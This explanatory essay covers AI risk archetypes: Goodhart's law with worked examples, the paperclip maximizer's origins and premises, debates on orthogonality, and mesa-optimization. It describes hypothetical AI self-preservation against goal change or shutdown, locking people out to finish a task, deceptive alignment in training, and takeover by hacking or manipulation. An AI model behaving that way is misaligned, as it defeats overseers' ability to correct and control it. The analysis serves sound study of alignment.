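# The paperclip maximizer and other archetypes of misaligned optimization in AI risk

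## What an optimizer is and how a good measure can produce bad results

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it converts everything within its reach into them. It is the most famous of several archetypes, or simplified pictures, that people use to think about how AI might cause great harm. Others replace the AI with a corporation, a competitive market, a state, or an entire society whose institutions slowly stop serving the people in them. In another, the AI pursues no consistent goal. None is a forecast, and people disagree about which of them resemble anything likely to happen.

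Most of these archetypes centre on an *optimizer*, a system or process that steers outcomes toward higher values of some measure. Its *objective* is the measure it actually increases, which may differ from the one its makers intended. The objective is very often a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something people care about but cannot measure directly. Profit can be a proxy for how useful a company is, a production quota for a country's prosperity, and a training score for how well an AI system behaves.

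### Planning and selection

Some optimizers plan, meaning that they estimate where each action leads and pick the one with the best estimate. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), describes the checkers programs of the time. They gave numerical weights to things like pieces gained and freedom of movement, scored each possible move and played the one with the highest score. The better programs also adjusted the weights to fit the wins in past games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the person who had programmed them.

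Selection needs neither an estimate nor anyone aiming at a goal. Variants differ, those that do better on some measure survive or multiply, and the average score rises. In the simplest version, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses, a threshold removes every option that scores too low. Evolution repeats the process, with each generation descending from the survivors of the last. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes an economic model in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. A few "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than one for one, and the market cannot perfectly tell them from the rest. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero, although nothing in the model plans that outcome.

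Organizations do some of both. People set targets and draw up strategies, while units that score well get bigger budgets and more promotions, often without anyone knowing why they score well. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* is an attempt to model this mixture. It starts from cultural evolution and adds people who act with goals in mind, drawing on the literature on incentives, including Steven Kerr's much-cited business paper "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B".

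The distinction between planning and selection matters most when someone tries to intervene. A good enough planner can foresee a correction and work around it. Selection involves no foresight, but it has no off switch and no one to persuade, and if one participant drops out, another takes its place.

### Misaligned with whom

A planner is misaligned when its objective differs from what its makers, or the people it affects, want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, judge an AI system by the wants of its *principal*, the user, designer or company on whose behalf it acts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) instead uses the "true welfare of relevant humans" as its standard. A news feed that maximizes advertising revenue exactly as its owner asked meets the first standard but may well fail the second. A further difficulty with current AI systems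 is that training produces an optimizer, but nobody can be sure what it optimizes. Hadfield and Koh compare this to the gaps in any contract.

Misalignment is always with someone or something in particular. A process of selection has no makers and no intentions, so it can't be misaligned with what its makers wanted. It can be misaligned only in the sense that what spreads is bad for the people who live with it. An organization can be misaligned with several groups at once. Managers who enrich themselves at the owners' expense are misaligned with the owners, which economists call a principal-agent problem. A firm whose managers serve the owners perfectly can still be misaligned with the town downstream.

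Four questions are enough to take any of the archetypes apart:

1. What does the optimizer push up?
2. By what process: planning, selection or a mixture?
3. How does harm follow?
4. What could correct it?

### Midas and the bottle factory

The oldest version of the worry is the story of King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold and then starves because his food does too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell read the wish as an incomplete description of what he wanted. Wiener collected several similar tales. The sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener thought machines would carry out instructions literally, as magic does in these stories.

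Wiener's most useful example is an undramatic one, a factory run by a program that maximizes its output of bottles. The factory fills a warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy, which bankrupts the owner. The owner only had to stop production, but finds this out six months too late. That delay was Wiener's main concern. Criticism of what a fast machine does may come long after it could have helped, so people had better make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He applied the same reasoning to a machine trained on war games, which might win on points at the cost of national survival. Four years later, in a passage that The Marginalian (2019) reprints, he was still writing that people must put the right questions to machines in advance.

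Stories like these show that granting a request literally can go badly wrong. They don't show how closely a request must match what the person wants before granting it does more good than harm, which is a statistical question.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Most people know the rule in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) quote in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have had the idea first, according to *Building less-flawed metrics*. He was concerned about people who corrupt an indicator because others judge them by it.

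Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that all go by the name Goodhart's law. To see how they differ, suppose a basketball club wants good players but drafts on height alone, as in an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019).

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, and it affects every inexact measure. Height correlates imperfectly with basketball skill, so a team that picks the tallest candidates also selects for whatever makes height differ from skill. The recruits are good, but less good than their height suggested.

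*Extremal* Goodhart occurs at extreme values of a measure, where its relationship to the goal changes. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. The cause may be a rule fitted too simply to ordinary cases, a real change in the world past some boundary, or a change in the instrument, such as a wind gauge that reads low in winds beyond its design limit. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind, because the change can come sharply and with little warning as a system scales up.

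In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. For example, thick soles add height but not skill. Manheim and Garrabrant give a subtler example, in which a planner uses a wind-speed model to site windmills and builds enough of them to change the wind.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own, such as recruits who lie about their height. The standard case is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. (Manheim and Garrabrant are careful to say "supposedly".)

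*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional category is hardly what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection seems historically correct, because the relationship between the measure and the goal doesn't collapse in the regressional case. The regressional category is still worth keeping as a baseline that shows how much trouble error causes by itself.

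### When error only disappoints

Let V be the true value of an option and E the error in measuring it. Both are normal variables (bell curves) with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. The proxy is U = V + E. For an option with score u, the expected true value is

u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)) = u/2.

An option picked at U = 3 therefore has an expected V of 1.5, so on average half of its score is luck. About one option in sixty scores that high, and such an option has about a 2 percent chance of being worse than average. An expected V of 1.5 is still well above the 0 expected from a random pick. Selecting for even higher scores raises it further, to 5 at U = 10. Among the very top options, the score becomes less and less useful for telling which is best, but true value keeps rising on average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this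 pattern benign.

This result depends partly on value and error being independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi give the formula for when they are correlated. With variances a and b and covariance c, the expected value equals (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the score. If a stays at 1 but b is 4 and c is −1.5, the error is large and tends to be high where the value is low. The multiplier is then −0.25, and an option at U = 3 has an expected V of −0.75. The scores have the same spread as before, so someone looking only at the scores could not detect the difference. Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign result excludes this case by requiring that the value vary more than the error.

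### Heavy tails

Damage can also come from the shape of the error. A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values, though rare, are far less rare than under a bell curve. Take the first example again, with V and E independent and both of variance 1, but let the density of E be proportional to 1/(1 + e²)², which has a heavy tail. The expected true value becomes:

| Score U | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, heavy-tailed error |
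|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two cases are practically the same at a score of 3 but very different at 10, where a single extreme error is a much more likely explanation for the score than a fairly large error combined with real merit.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. If the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, extreme selection on U brings the expected V back to the average for unselected options, but not below it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same rise and fall for a goal with an upper limit and an error that follows a power law, and they estimated how selective one can safely be. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting anything narrower than the top 49 percent can backfire. At 0.99, the limit is 14 percent. Selecting the top 1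 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

The harm can be unlimited only if the error depends on the value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but has a thicker tail for worse options. As selection on U gets stronger, it picks worse and worse options, and the expected V goes to minus infinity. They also simulated a content recommender whose designers underestimate how strongly past viewing shapes what users ask for. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, which many people would be happy with. Yet the candidate that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate available. The simulation is not compelling evidence about real recommenders, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present it as such.

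To see which kind of tail real measures have, Kwa and colleagues looked at two reward models, which are learned stand-ins for human judgement that developers use to train chatbots. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, with one ambiguous case, which is mildly reassuring about the tails. But this result doesn't support the assumption of independence, which Kwa and colleagues think probably fails in practice.

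### What the measure leaves out

Value can fall as error rises when the measure omits something that competes for resources with what the measure counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse this situation using the example of a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are finite, so the model caps the sum of the four squares at 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

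Suppose the feed starts in chronological order, with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The proxy is 2 and total value is 16. Optimization raises revenue and engagement to 5 each while diversity and well-being fall to 5 each, which brings total value to 20, the most the cap allows. Up to this point, total value has risen with the proxy. But the proxy can still rise, so the optimizer continues. When revenue and engagement reach 7 each and diversity and well-being fall to 1 each, the proxy is 14 and total value is back to 16. The proxy peaks just above 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero. Total value is then also about 14, which is less than it was at the start.

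Value falls no lower than zero in this example, but in the general theorem it ends up below any given level, provided that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. The theorem assumes that people value more of every feature, that every feature uses up the shared resources, and that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. It also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the optimizer gets as close as possible to the best attainable score. These last two assumptions are the easiest to doubt outside the model, where people revise their measures and most optimizers stop far short of the limit. The early rise in value from 16 to 20 matters as much as the later fall. Hospitals that set a maximum stay in the emergency department are using a proxy for avoiding inappropriately long waits. *Beyond Targets* points out that the studies that documented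 distortions from such targets also found genuine improvements.

A proxy can also fail by including too much. In the toy world of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the final goal gives a large reward, but pursuing it commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state that gives little. The agent can also stay on a stepping stone indefinitely. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the stepping stone, the policy with the highest average proxy reward is to stay there forever.

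Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two corrections from their assumptions. The first is for the optimizer to hold every omitted feature constant, so that each gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to do because nobody has a list of what the proxy omits. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy so that it always covers the features that currently matter most. This works if the optimizer does not waste resources and does not change the world faster than people can react. The condition about speed is a mathematical version of Wiener's point about the bottle factory. The second correction also requires that the optimizer not obstruct the revisions.

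None of this work addresses human extinction. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) reviews several papers on Goodhart's law, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, and notes that none is directly concerned with which models would be informative about harm on that scale. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy come closer in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They concede that most known cases of reward hacking, where an AI system scores well in a way its designers did not intend, have been benign, then consider a very capable agent pursuing a fixed objective that judges only outcomes. In their model, random behaviour is safe because causing a catastrophe takes competence; an untrained robot just falls over. To make the fixed objective safe for a competent agent, its designers would have to supply the amount of information needed to identify a safe outcome, multiplied by the number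 of backup outcomes needed in case the first is out of reach. For a coding agent, they estimate this at perhaps millions or billions of terabytes.

The estimate relies on the strong assumption that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping similar outcomes, but it still assumes the groups are independent, and people and trained models generalize much better than that. Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, however little information the designers can supply, there is some proxy for which an agent with suitably limited capabilities does better than no informed agent at all. The proof shows that such a limit exists but does not show how to find it.

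## The paperclip maximizer

The paperclip maximizer is the extreme case of a capable agent with a fixed objective, in which the objective is trivial and the agent can do almost anything. The example dates from 2003, and people have used it to illustrate two quite different mistakes.

### Two texts from 2003

The earliest known mention of the paperclip example is in a message the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. He was worried about hostile AIs whose only impressive quality would be "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He didn't explain the example or present it as new.

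The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a fuller version that summer in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a paper about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He first uses paperclips to illustrate that an AI need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be "something completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he describes well-meaning programmers making a "big mistake" that leads the AI to turn the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. The paper is still fairly optimistic. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could help with disease, poverty and the dangers of other technologies, and concludes that building one with great care, as soon as possible, seems to minimize the overall risk.

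The dates don't show who had the idea first. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that began in late July, so he must have written it earlier, possibly before Yudkowsky's message. The paper cites two of Yudkowsky's works but credits nobody with the paperclip idea. Yudkowsky believes he was first, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message of his describing the idea, but nobody seems to have found one.

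### The argument in five premises

Neither text sets out the argument step by step. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. *Orthogonality.* An agent can be extremely intelligent and have almost any final goal, including making paperclips.
2. *An open-ended goal.* However many paperclips exist, the agent's objective ranks having more of them higher.
3. *Decisive capability.* The agent can overcome anyone who tries to stop it.
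4. *Indifference.* Nothing in the objective gives any weight to people.
5. *Conversion.* The agent can turn what people need to live, and people themselves, into paperclips or the means of making them.

An agent that fits all five would use up whatever people depend on, without any malice.

Bostrom (2012) named the first premise the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

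Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who is indifferent to any future pain that will fall on a Tuesday but cares about the rest in the normal way. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and would presumably use that skill to schedule painful events, such as dental work, for Tuesdays.

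One objection to the thesis is that some true beliefs, perhaps moral ones, move anyone who holds them to act. *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of the thesis as it appears in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, calls a version of this the "motivating belief objection". David Hume would answer that no belief can motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom welcomes Hume's support but tries not to depend on it. Even if Hume was wrong, an agent's existing desires might be strong enough to override whatever motivation the belief adds. A very intelligent agent might also never acquire such beliefs, or engineers might build a system that has nothing much like human beliefs and desires.

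The second premise makes the agent insatiable. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* defines value as proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, so the trillionth paperclip is worth as much as the first. The agent only has to choose, from the actions it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips, so its calculations need not be perfect.

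As for the last two premises, an article from Oxford University Press gives two reasons why such an agent might kill people: they could switch it off, and it could use the atoms in their bodies. The first reason applies to many goals besides paperclips, which is the idea behind instrumental convergence. Bostrom's 2012 paper describes an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Even this goal has physical consequences, because more computers can calculate more decimals, and computers use matter and energy.

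### A literal instruction or an accidental goal

Nobody would want a superintelligence to have this goal, but one could end up with it in two ways, which call for different remedies.

In one kind of failure, people specify a goal badly and the AI pursues exactly what they specified, as in the Midas story. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first the only way it can do that is to be useful, so it answers questions well and earns money. Once it is intelligent enough, it finds that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. AI researchers call this an *outer alignment* failure, because the fault lies in the goal that people chose and a better goal would have prevented it.

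In the other account, developers aim for a sensible goal, but the process that builds the AI leaves it with a different one that looks random from a human point of view. This is an *inner alignment* failure. Rewording the AI's instructions would not help, because the goal did not come from them. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant this all along, according to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion takes place. The "paperclips" in his version are tiny molecular shapes that happen to resemble paperclips and to score highest under the AI's objective. LessWrong renamed its page after these "squiggles" because so many readers had pictured an AI following orders from an office-supply company.

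Bostrom's 2003 paper leans toward the first account, because it assumes that designers decide an AI's original motives. But a mistake in designing a goal system could include much more than a badly worded order. Yudkowsky's message of March 2003 is too short to support either account. The history matters less than the distinction between the two accounts, because several objections to the paperclip maximizer work against one version but have little force against the other.

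### Exactly one million paperclips

Dropping the second premise by giving the agent a goal it can finish may not remove the danger. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) retells Bostrom's example of an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. The AI makes them, checks its count repeatedly, and eventually converts the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips more accurately.

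This sounds absurd, but the arithmetic is simple. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0. The agent has made its paperclips and is 99.9999 percent sure that there are exactly a million, which leaves a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake. Suppose that each recount finds and fixes 90 percent of whatever mistakes remain and never introduces new ones. The expected values are:

- stop now: 0.999999
- recount once, then stop: 0.9999999

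The first recount gains 0.0000009, the second a tenth of that, and the third a tenth of that again. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. If the agent's objective includes nothing else, another recount is always better than stopping, and so is building a better machine to do the recounting.

Now let the objective subtract a small cost for each recount. The agent continues only while the gain from the next recount is larger than the cost:

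| Cost of one recount, where success is worth 1 | Recounts before the agent stops |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No limit |
| One trillionth | 6 |
| One hundred-millionth | 2 |
| One millionth | 0 |

Even a cost of one trillionth ends the process after six recounts. Bostrom wrote in a 2012 footnote that an agent that wants 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". Retellings tend to omit this condition. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter of the 2014 book, describes an agent with a goal of ten paperclips for which becoming more certain is *always* more valuable than stopping.

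For a finite goal plus a small cost to be safe, the cost has to cover the right things. Suppose each recount costs one hundred-millionth, whatever its size. Two ordinary recounts then have a net gain of 0.97 millionths. A single gigantic recount that uses every computer on Earth and catches practically every mistake has a net gain of 0.99 millionths, so the agent prefers it. Including electricity in the cost would fix this, but the cost might still omit land, water, or the people who were using the computers. The problem of omitted features in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model therefore also applies to the cost.

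A penalty that stops the recounting may also fail to restrain the agent earlier in the job. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that somebody will close the factory before the agent finishes. Eliminating that chance is worth up to 0.01, or 10,000 times the largest penalty in the table. The agent might therefore lock everyone out of the factory while it works, even though it would stop counting promptly afterward.

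Deadlines also help, but only partly. If the goal is to have a million paperclips at midnight tonight, nothing the agent does tomorrow can affect whether it succeeded, so checking after midnight is pointless. But the deadline doesn't limit what the agent does before midnight. Having several goals helps too, because recounting takes time away from the other goals, which is partly why people don't keep rechecking their work forever. But if the agent can finish all of its goals, it then has more things to check.

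### Understanding an instruction

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, understand that a person who asks for paperclips doesn't want the solar system dismantled, so the story seems dated to many people.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini develop this objection most fully in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A *language agent* is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to do its thinking and keeps its goals, beliefs and plans in files of ordinary sentences. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville. Each inhabitant starts with a written backstory that includes its job, relationships and goals. The program records what happens to the inhabitant, passes the important memories to the language model, and gets back a plan for the next day. Anyone can open the files and read what an agent is trying to do. Because the goal is a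 sentence and the model interprets sentences by their ordinary meaning, the designers don't have to translate what they want into a mathematical reward, a step that often goes wrong. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the arrival of such agents should lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI by a factor of about ten.

AI Frontiers adds that models that learn by imitating human text seem to pick up vaguely human goals along with human ways of reasoning, and that it is hard to imagine such a model neurotically re-counting the paperclips it has fetched for a user.

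The standard reply is that an AI can understand a wish without being motivated to fulfill it, just as a con artist can understand what other people want. The AI in Bostrom's story of the happy sponsor may understand that the sponsor doesn't want electrodes. But its goal is the sponsor's happiness as specified, so it doesn't base its choice on what the sponsor would have wanted.

This reply is right as far as it goes, but if a system can work out what people mean, its designers can try to make "do what we mean" the goal, so that the system uses that understanding to decide what to do. Bostrom suggested as much in 2003, when he wrote that people could ask a superintelligence to help determine "the real intention of our request". Language agents come close to that suggestion. They interpret the sentence in the file with common sense, and that interpretation guides the plan. This makes the overly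 literal version of the story much less plausible than it was in 2003.

The squiggle version still applies because the language model that reads the file is itself a product of training. If that training gave it tendencies of its own, the sentence in the file is only one influence on what it does, and reading the file won't reveal the others. A related concern, raised in AI Frontiers, is about newer reasoning models, which go through a second phase of training that rewards correct answers to hard problems. That phase optimizes for results, more like the training of a chess engine, and it could pull models away from the human habits they picked up by imitation.

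### Two senses of intelligence

A more philosophical objection is that the argument only appears to work because the word "intelligence" changes meaning. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that the first premise needs *general* intelligence, the kind people have, only more of it, while the second holds for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, and a machine with more general intelligence could presumably do so too.

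Müller and Cannon develop this point with an imaginary, far more capable version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. In the usual telling, it can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. A real game-playing program is harmless because it never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider more than the game, and they see no reason why it would still be unable to consider its own goal.

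In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) accepts that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its goal, but argues that it would judge any change by the goal it still has. A paperclip maximizer considering a switch to preserving ecosystems would evaluate the switch by the number of paperclips that would result, and by that standard the switch nearly always looks bad. The agent could also consider the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility". If "utility" means whatever serves the agent's own goal, the sentence is false for that agent, and greater intelligence would make it less likely to accept the sentence. If "utility" means something else, such as the balance of pleasure over suffering, the agent can agree that the sentence is true and keep making paperclips.

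People who revise a goal after reflection usually do so because it conflicts with something else they care about. The paperclip maximizer cares only about paperclips, so it has no such reason to change its goal. Bostrom used the same reasoning in 2003 to argue that an AI with a friendly top goal would keep it. He also noted that people may not have a top goal at all. The reasoning therefore need not apply to them, or to an AI with a messy collection of drives.

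Häggström points out a gap in his own reply. It assumes that a stable final goal of this kind is possible, which is part of what Müller and Cannon dispute. The assumption would fail if objective moral facts existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any agent that discovered them had to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, though he doesn't rule it out. Even if it were true, humans might not be safe. If the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence that obeyed it might replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

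Häggström has the stronger case on whether the argument is valid. The argument relies on instrumental intelligence throughout, since it only needs an agent that is very good at reaching its goal across the whole range of real-world situations. Müller and Cannon grant that such an agent is possible and accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage. Their remaining doubt is whether real systems would have such tidy goals, which conceptual analysis can't resolve.

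### One agent far ahead of the rest

Decisive capability is the premise that depends most on circumstances. In 2003 Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, which would leave the first superintelligence without a serious rival. With a slower transition, or several projects close together, a paperclip maximizer would face other powerful AIs. *Superintelligence 8*, another chapter summary, lists abilities that would help an AI take control, including hacking, strategy and social manipulation, and notes that Bostrom measures them relative to other nearby agents. An AI that can break into any system run by people may fail against systems defended by equally capable AIs.

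In his 2012 paper, Bostrom concedes that competition among comparable agents complicates the reasoning in ways that nobody fully understands. Häggström illustrates how strange the results could be with a story in which a stronger AI that cares about ecosystems captures a paperclip maximizer and offers it a choice. If the maximizer refuses to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. On the two classical theories of rational choice, the maximizer agrees because that leads to more paperclips.

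Rival AIs protect people only if some of them value people or need them. Two AIs with different goals that don't involve humans might lose less by dividing the world than by fighting over it. An AI that can't yet win also has reason to behave well until it can. The AI that calculates pi cooperates only as long as cooperation leads to more decimals. One argument on LessWrong is that a takeover wouldn't require an AI far more intelligent than everyone else. In a society that already runs mostly on automated systems, the first borderline general AI might take over the rest with a fairly narrow trick.

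These replies are reasonable, but they change the argument. The outcome no longer depends only on one machine's intelligence, as it did in the original story, but also on who controls what, how well other systems defend themselves and how much of the economy still needs people.

### Narrow goals in ordinary agents

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor has argued that paperclip maximizers of a limited sort are normal. Some people spend years trying to finish an old video game a few seconds faster, number theorists work on problems with no foreseeable use, and, on a larger scale, companies pursue profit. These goals have little to do with human welfare in general, yet pursuing them often produces things that other people value. Number theory, for instance, led to a widely used method of encryption.

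A limited agent depends on others. Taylor discusses an imaginary alien ruler who can kill anyone at will and wants only gold. Sending everyone to the mines would be a poor policy, because miners need food and mining goes faster with machines that someone has to build. The alien does best by running a normal economy and taxing it. So an indifferent ruler with a ridiculous goal might provide fair courts and predictable taxes out of self-interest.

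This undercuts any quick inference from a narrow goal to a catastrophe, and it shows that the danger would come from an agent that doesn't need people. The alien needs them because it can't dig, cook or build for itself. A superintelligent AI with its own factories and robots could do all of those things, and Taylor agrees that such an agent would not need human help and would have a motive to limit what people can do. Narrow goals are common among people and organizations, but an agent that had one and needed no one else would be new.

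### From possible to likely

The thought experiment makes a good case that a superintelligence with a worthless goal is possible. How likely one is is a separate question, though discussions of orthogonality often confuse the two. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the axes of a graph, where each point is a possible agent, and argues that designers could in principle build an agent at almost any point. The agents people actually build might still all fall in one small corner. Bostrom says explicitly that he means logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal could be hard in practice.

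According to AI Frontiers, the classic arguments for AI risk usually add the assumption that an AI's goal is a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. That assumption is doubtful, though it would make catastrophe likely if true. Developers don't choose goals at random, and training that begins with billions of pages of human writing doesn't produce random goals either. Bostrom offered a more specific reason for concern in 2012, when he wrote that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. Language models complicate this claim, because they behave in recognizably human ways, at least in conversation, although no one has managed to write human values down in code.

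Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with one possibility between the view that an intelligent agent can have any goal and the view that every intelligent agent arrives at the same morality. An AI's goal might shift as the AI reflects and changes, and eventually settle at one of a limited number of stable end points. If so, developers couldn't give an AI whatever goal they liked. They would have to find out which end points are good for people and start the AI close enough to one of those.

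Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which assigns a probability to each step toward catastrophe and assumes that someone builds artificial general intelligence. Carlsmith gave a 40 percent chance that safe systems are much harder to build than equally capable unsafe ones. If they are, he gave a 65 percent chance that some systems meet conditions that lead them to seek power, then a 40 percent chance that this permanently disempowers humanity, and a 95 percent chance that the result is an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 10 percent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would lower the first and third figures a great deal and the second moderately. The paperclip maximizer is a reason not to set any of the four at zero, but choosing between 10 percent and 1 percent requires evidence about how real systems acquire their goals.

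## How training can give an AI system a goal nobody chose

Developers train a modern AI system by choosing a measure of good behaviour, running the system on a huge number of examples or tasks, and letting an algorithm adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to raise its score. They don't write goals into the system, so any goals it has are whatever tendencies developed as its score rose. In this archetype one optimizer produces another, and the squiggle maximizer is the extreme case.

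### Natural selection and contraception

The standard illustration is human evolution. Natural selection makes genes more common when their carriers leave more descendants. For most of human history, people who enjoyed sex, liked sweet food and cared for their children left more descendants than people who didn't, so genes for those desires spread. Genes for wanting as many descendants as possible apparently did not. Anyone who had to work out whether eating a piece of fruit would lead to more descendants would have done it slowly and badly. The simpler desires were good enough because, in that environment, they led to much the same behaviour as wanting descendants would have.

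Then people invented reliable contraception. Hundreds of millions of them use it, even though they understand that sex evolved because it passes on their genes. Learning what evolution selected for didn't make them want it. Hardly any man, for example, tries to donate as much sperm as he can to sperm banks, although that would be an extremely effective way to pass on his genes.

The comparison with AI mostly concerns *reinforcement learning*. In this kind of training, the system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a simple program or another AI.

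| | Human evolution | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Number of descendants | Score from the grader |
| Behaviour that raised it | Having sex, eating sweet food, caring for children | Whatever earned high scores on the training tasks |
| Goal of the resulting system | Pleasure, affection, status and much else | Possibly the task, the score, or something that accompanied them |
| Where goal and measure separate | Contraception, artificial sweeteners | Situations unlike the training tasks |

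Two systems that behave identically on every training task get identical scores, even if their goals differ, so training based on those scores can't favour the one with the right goal.

### Systems that optimize on their own account

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave this archetype its technical vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A *base optimizer*, such as a training algorithm, searches for a system that does well on a *base objective*. If the system it finds is also an optimizer, that system is a *mesa-optimizer* with a *mesa-objective* of its own, which may or may not match the base objective. ("Mesa" is meant to be the opposite of "meta".)

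A mesa-optimizer is a system that searches through possible outputs or plans and rates them by an objective represented inside it. Many products of optimization don't do this. People have optimized bottle caps to keep liquid in bottles, but the caps don't optimize anything, and a trained network might likewise be a huge collection of learned responses that happen to work. Today's AI agents clearly plan, often in plain English, but it is much less clear that a single stable objective governs their plans.

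Hubinger and colleagues were most worried about *deceptive alignment*. A mesa-optimizer that understood it was in training might behave well to keep training from changing its objective. It would then pass its tests for as long as passing them served that objective.

### The boat and the coin

Early examples of reward hacking and goal misgeneralization show how different the two are, though people often use these terms and "mesa-optimization" almost interchangeably.

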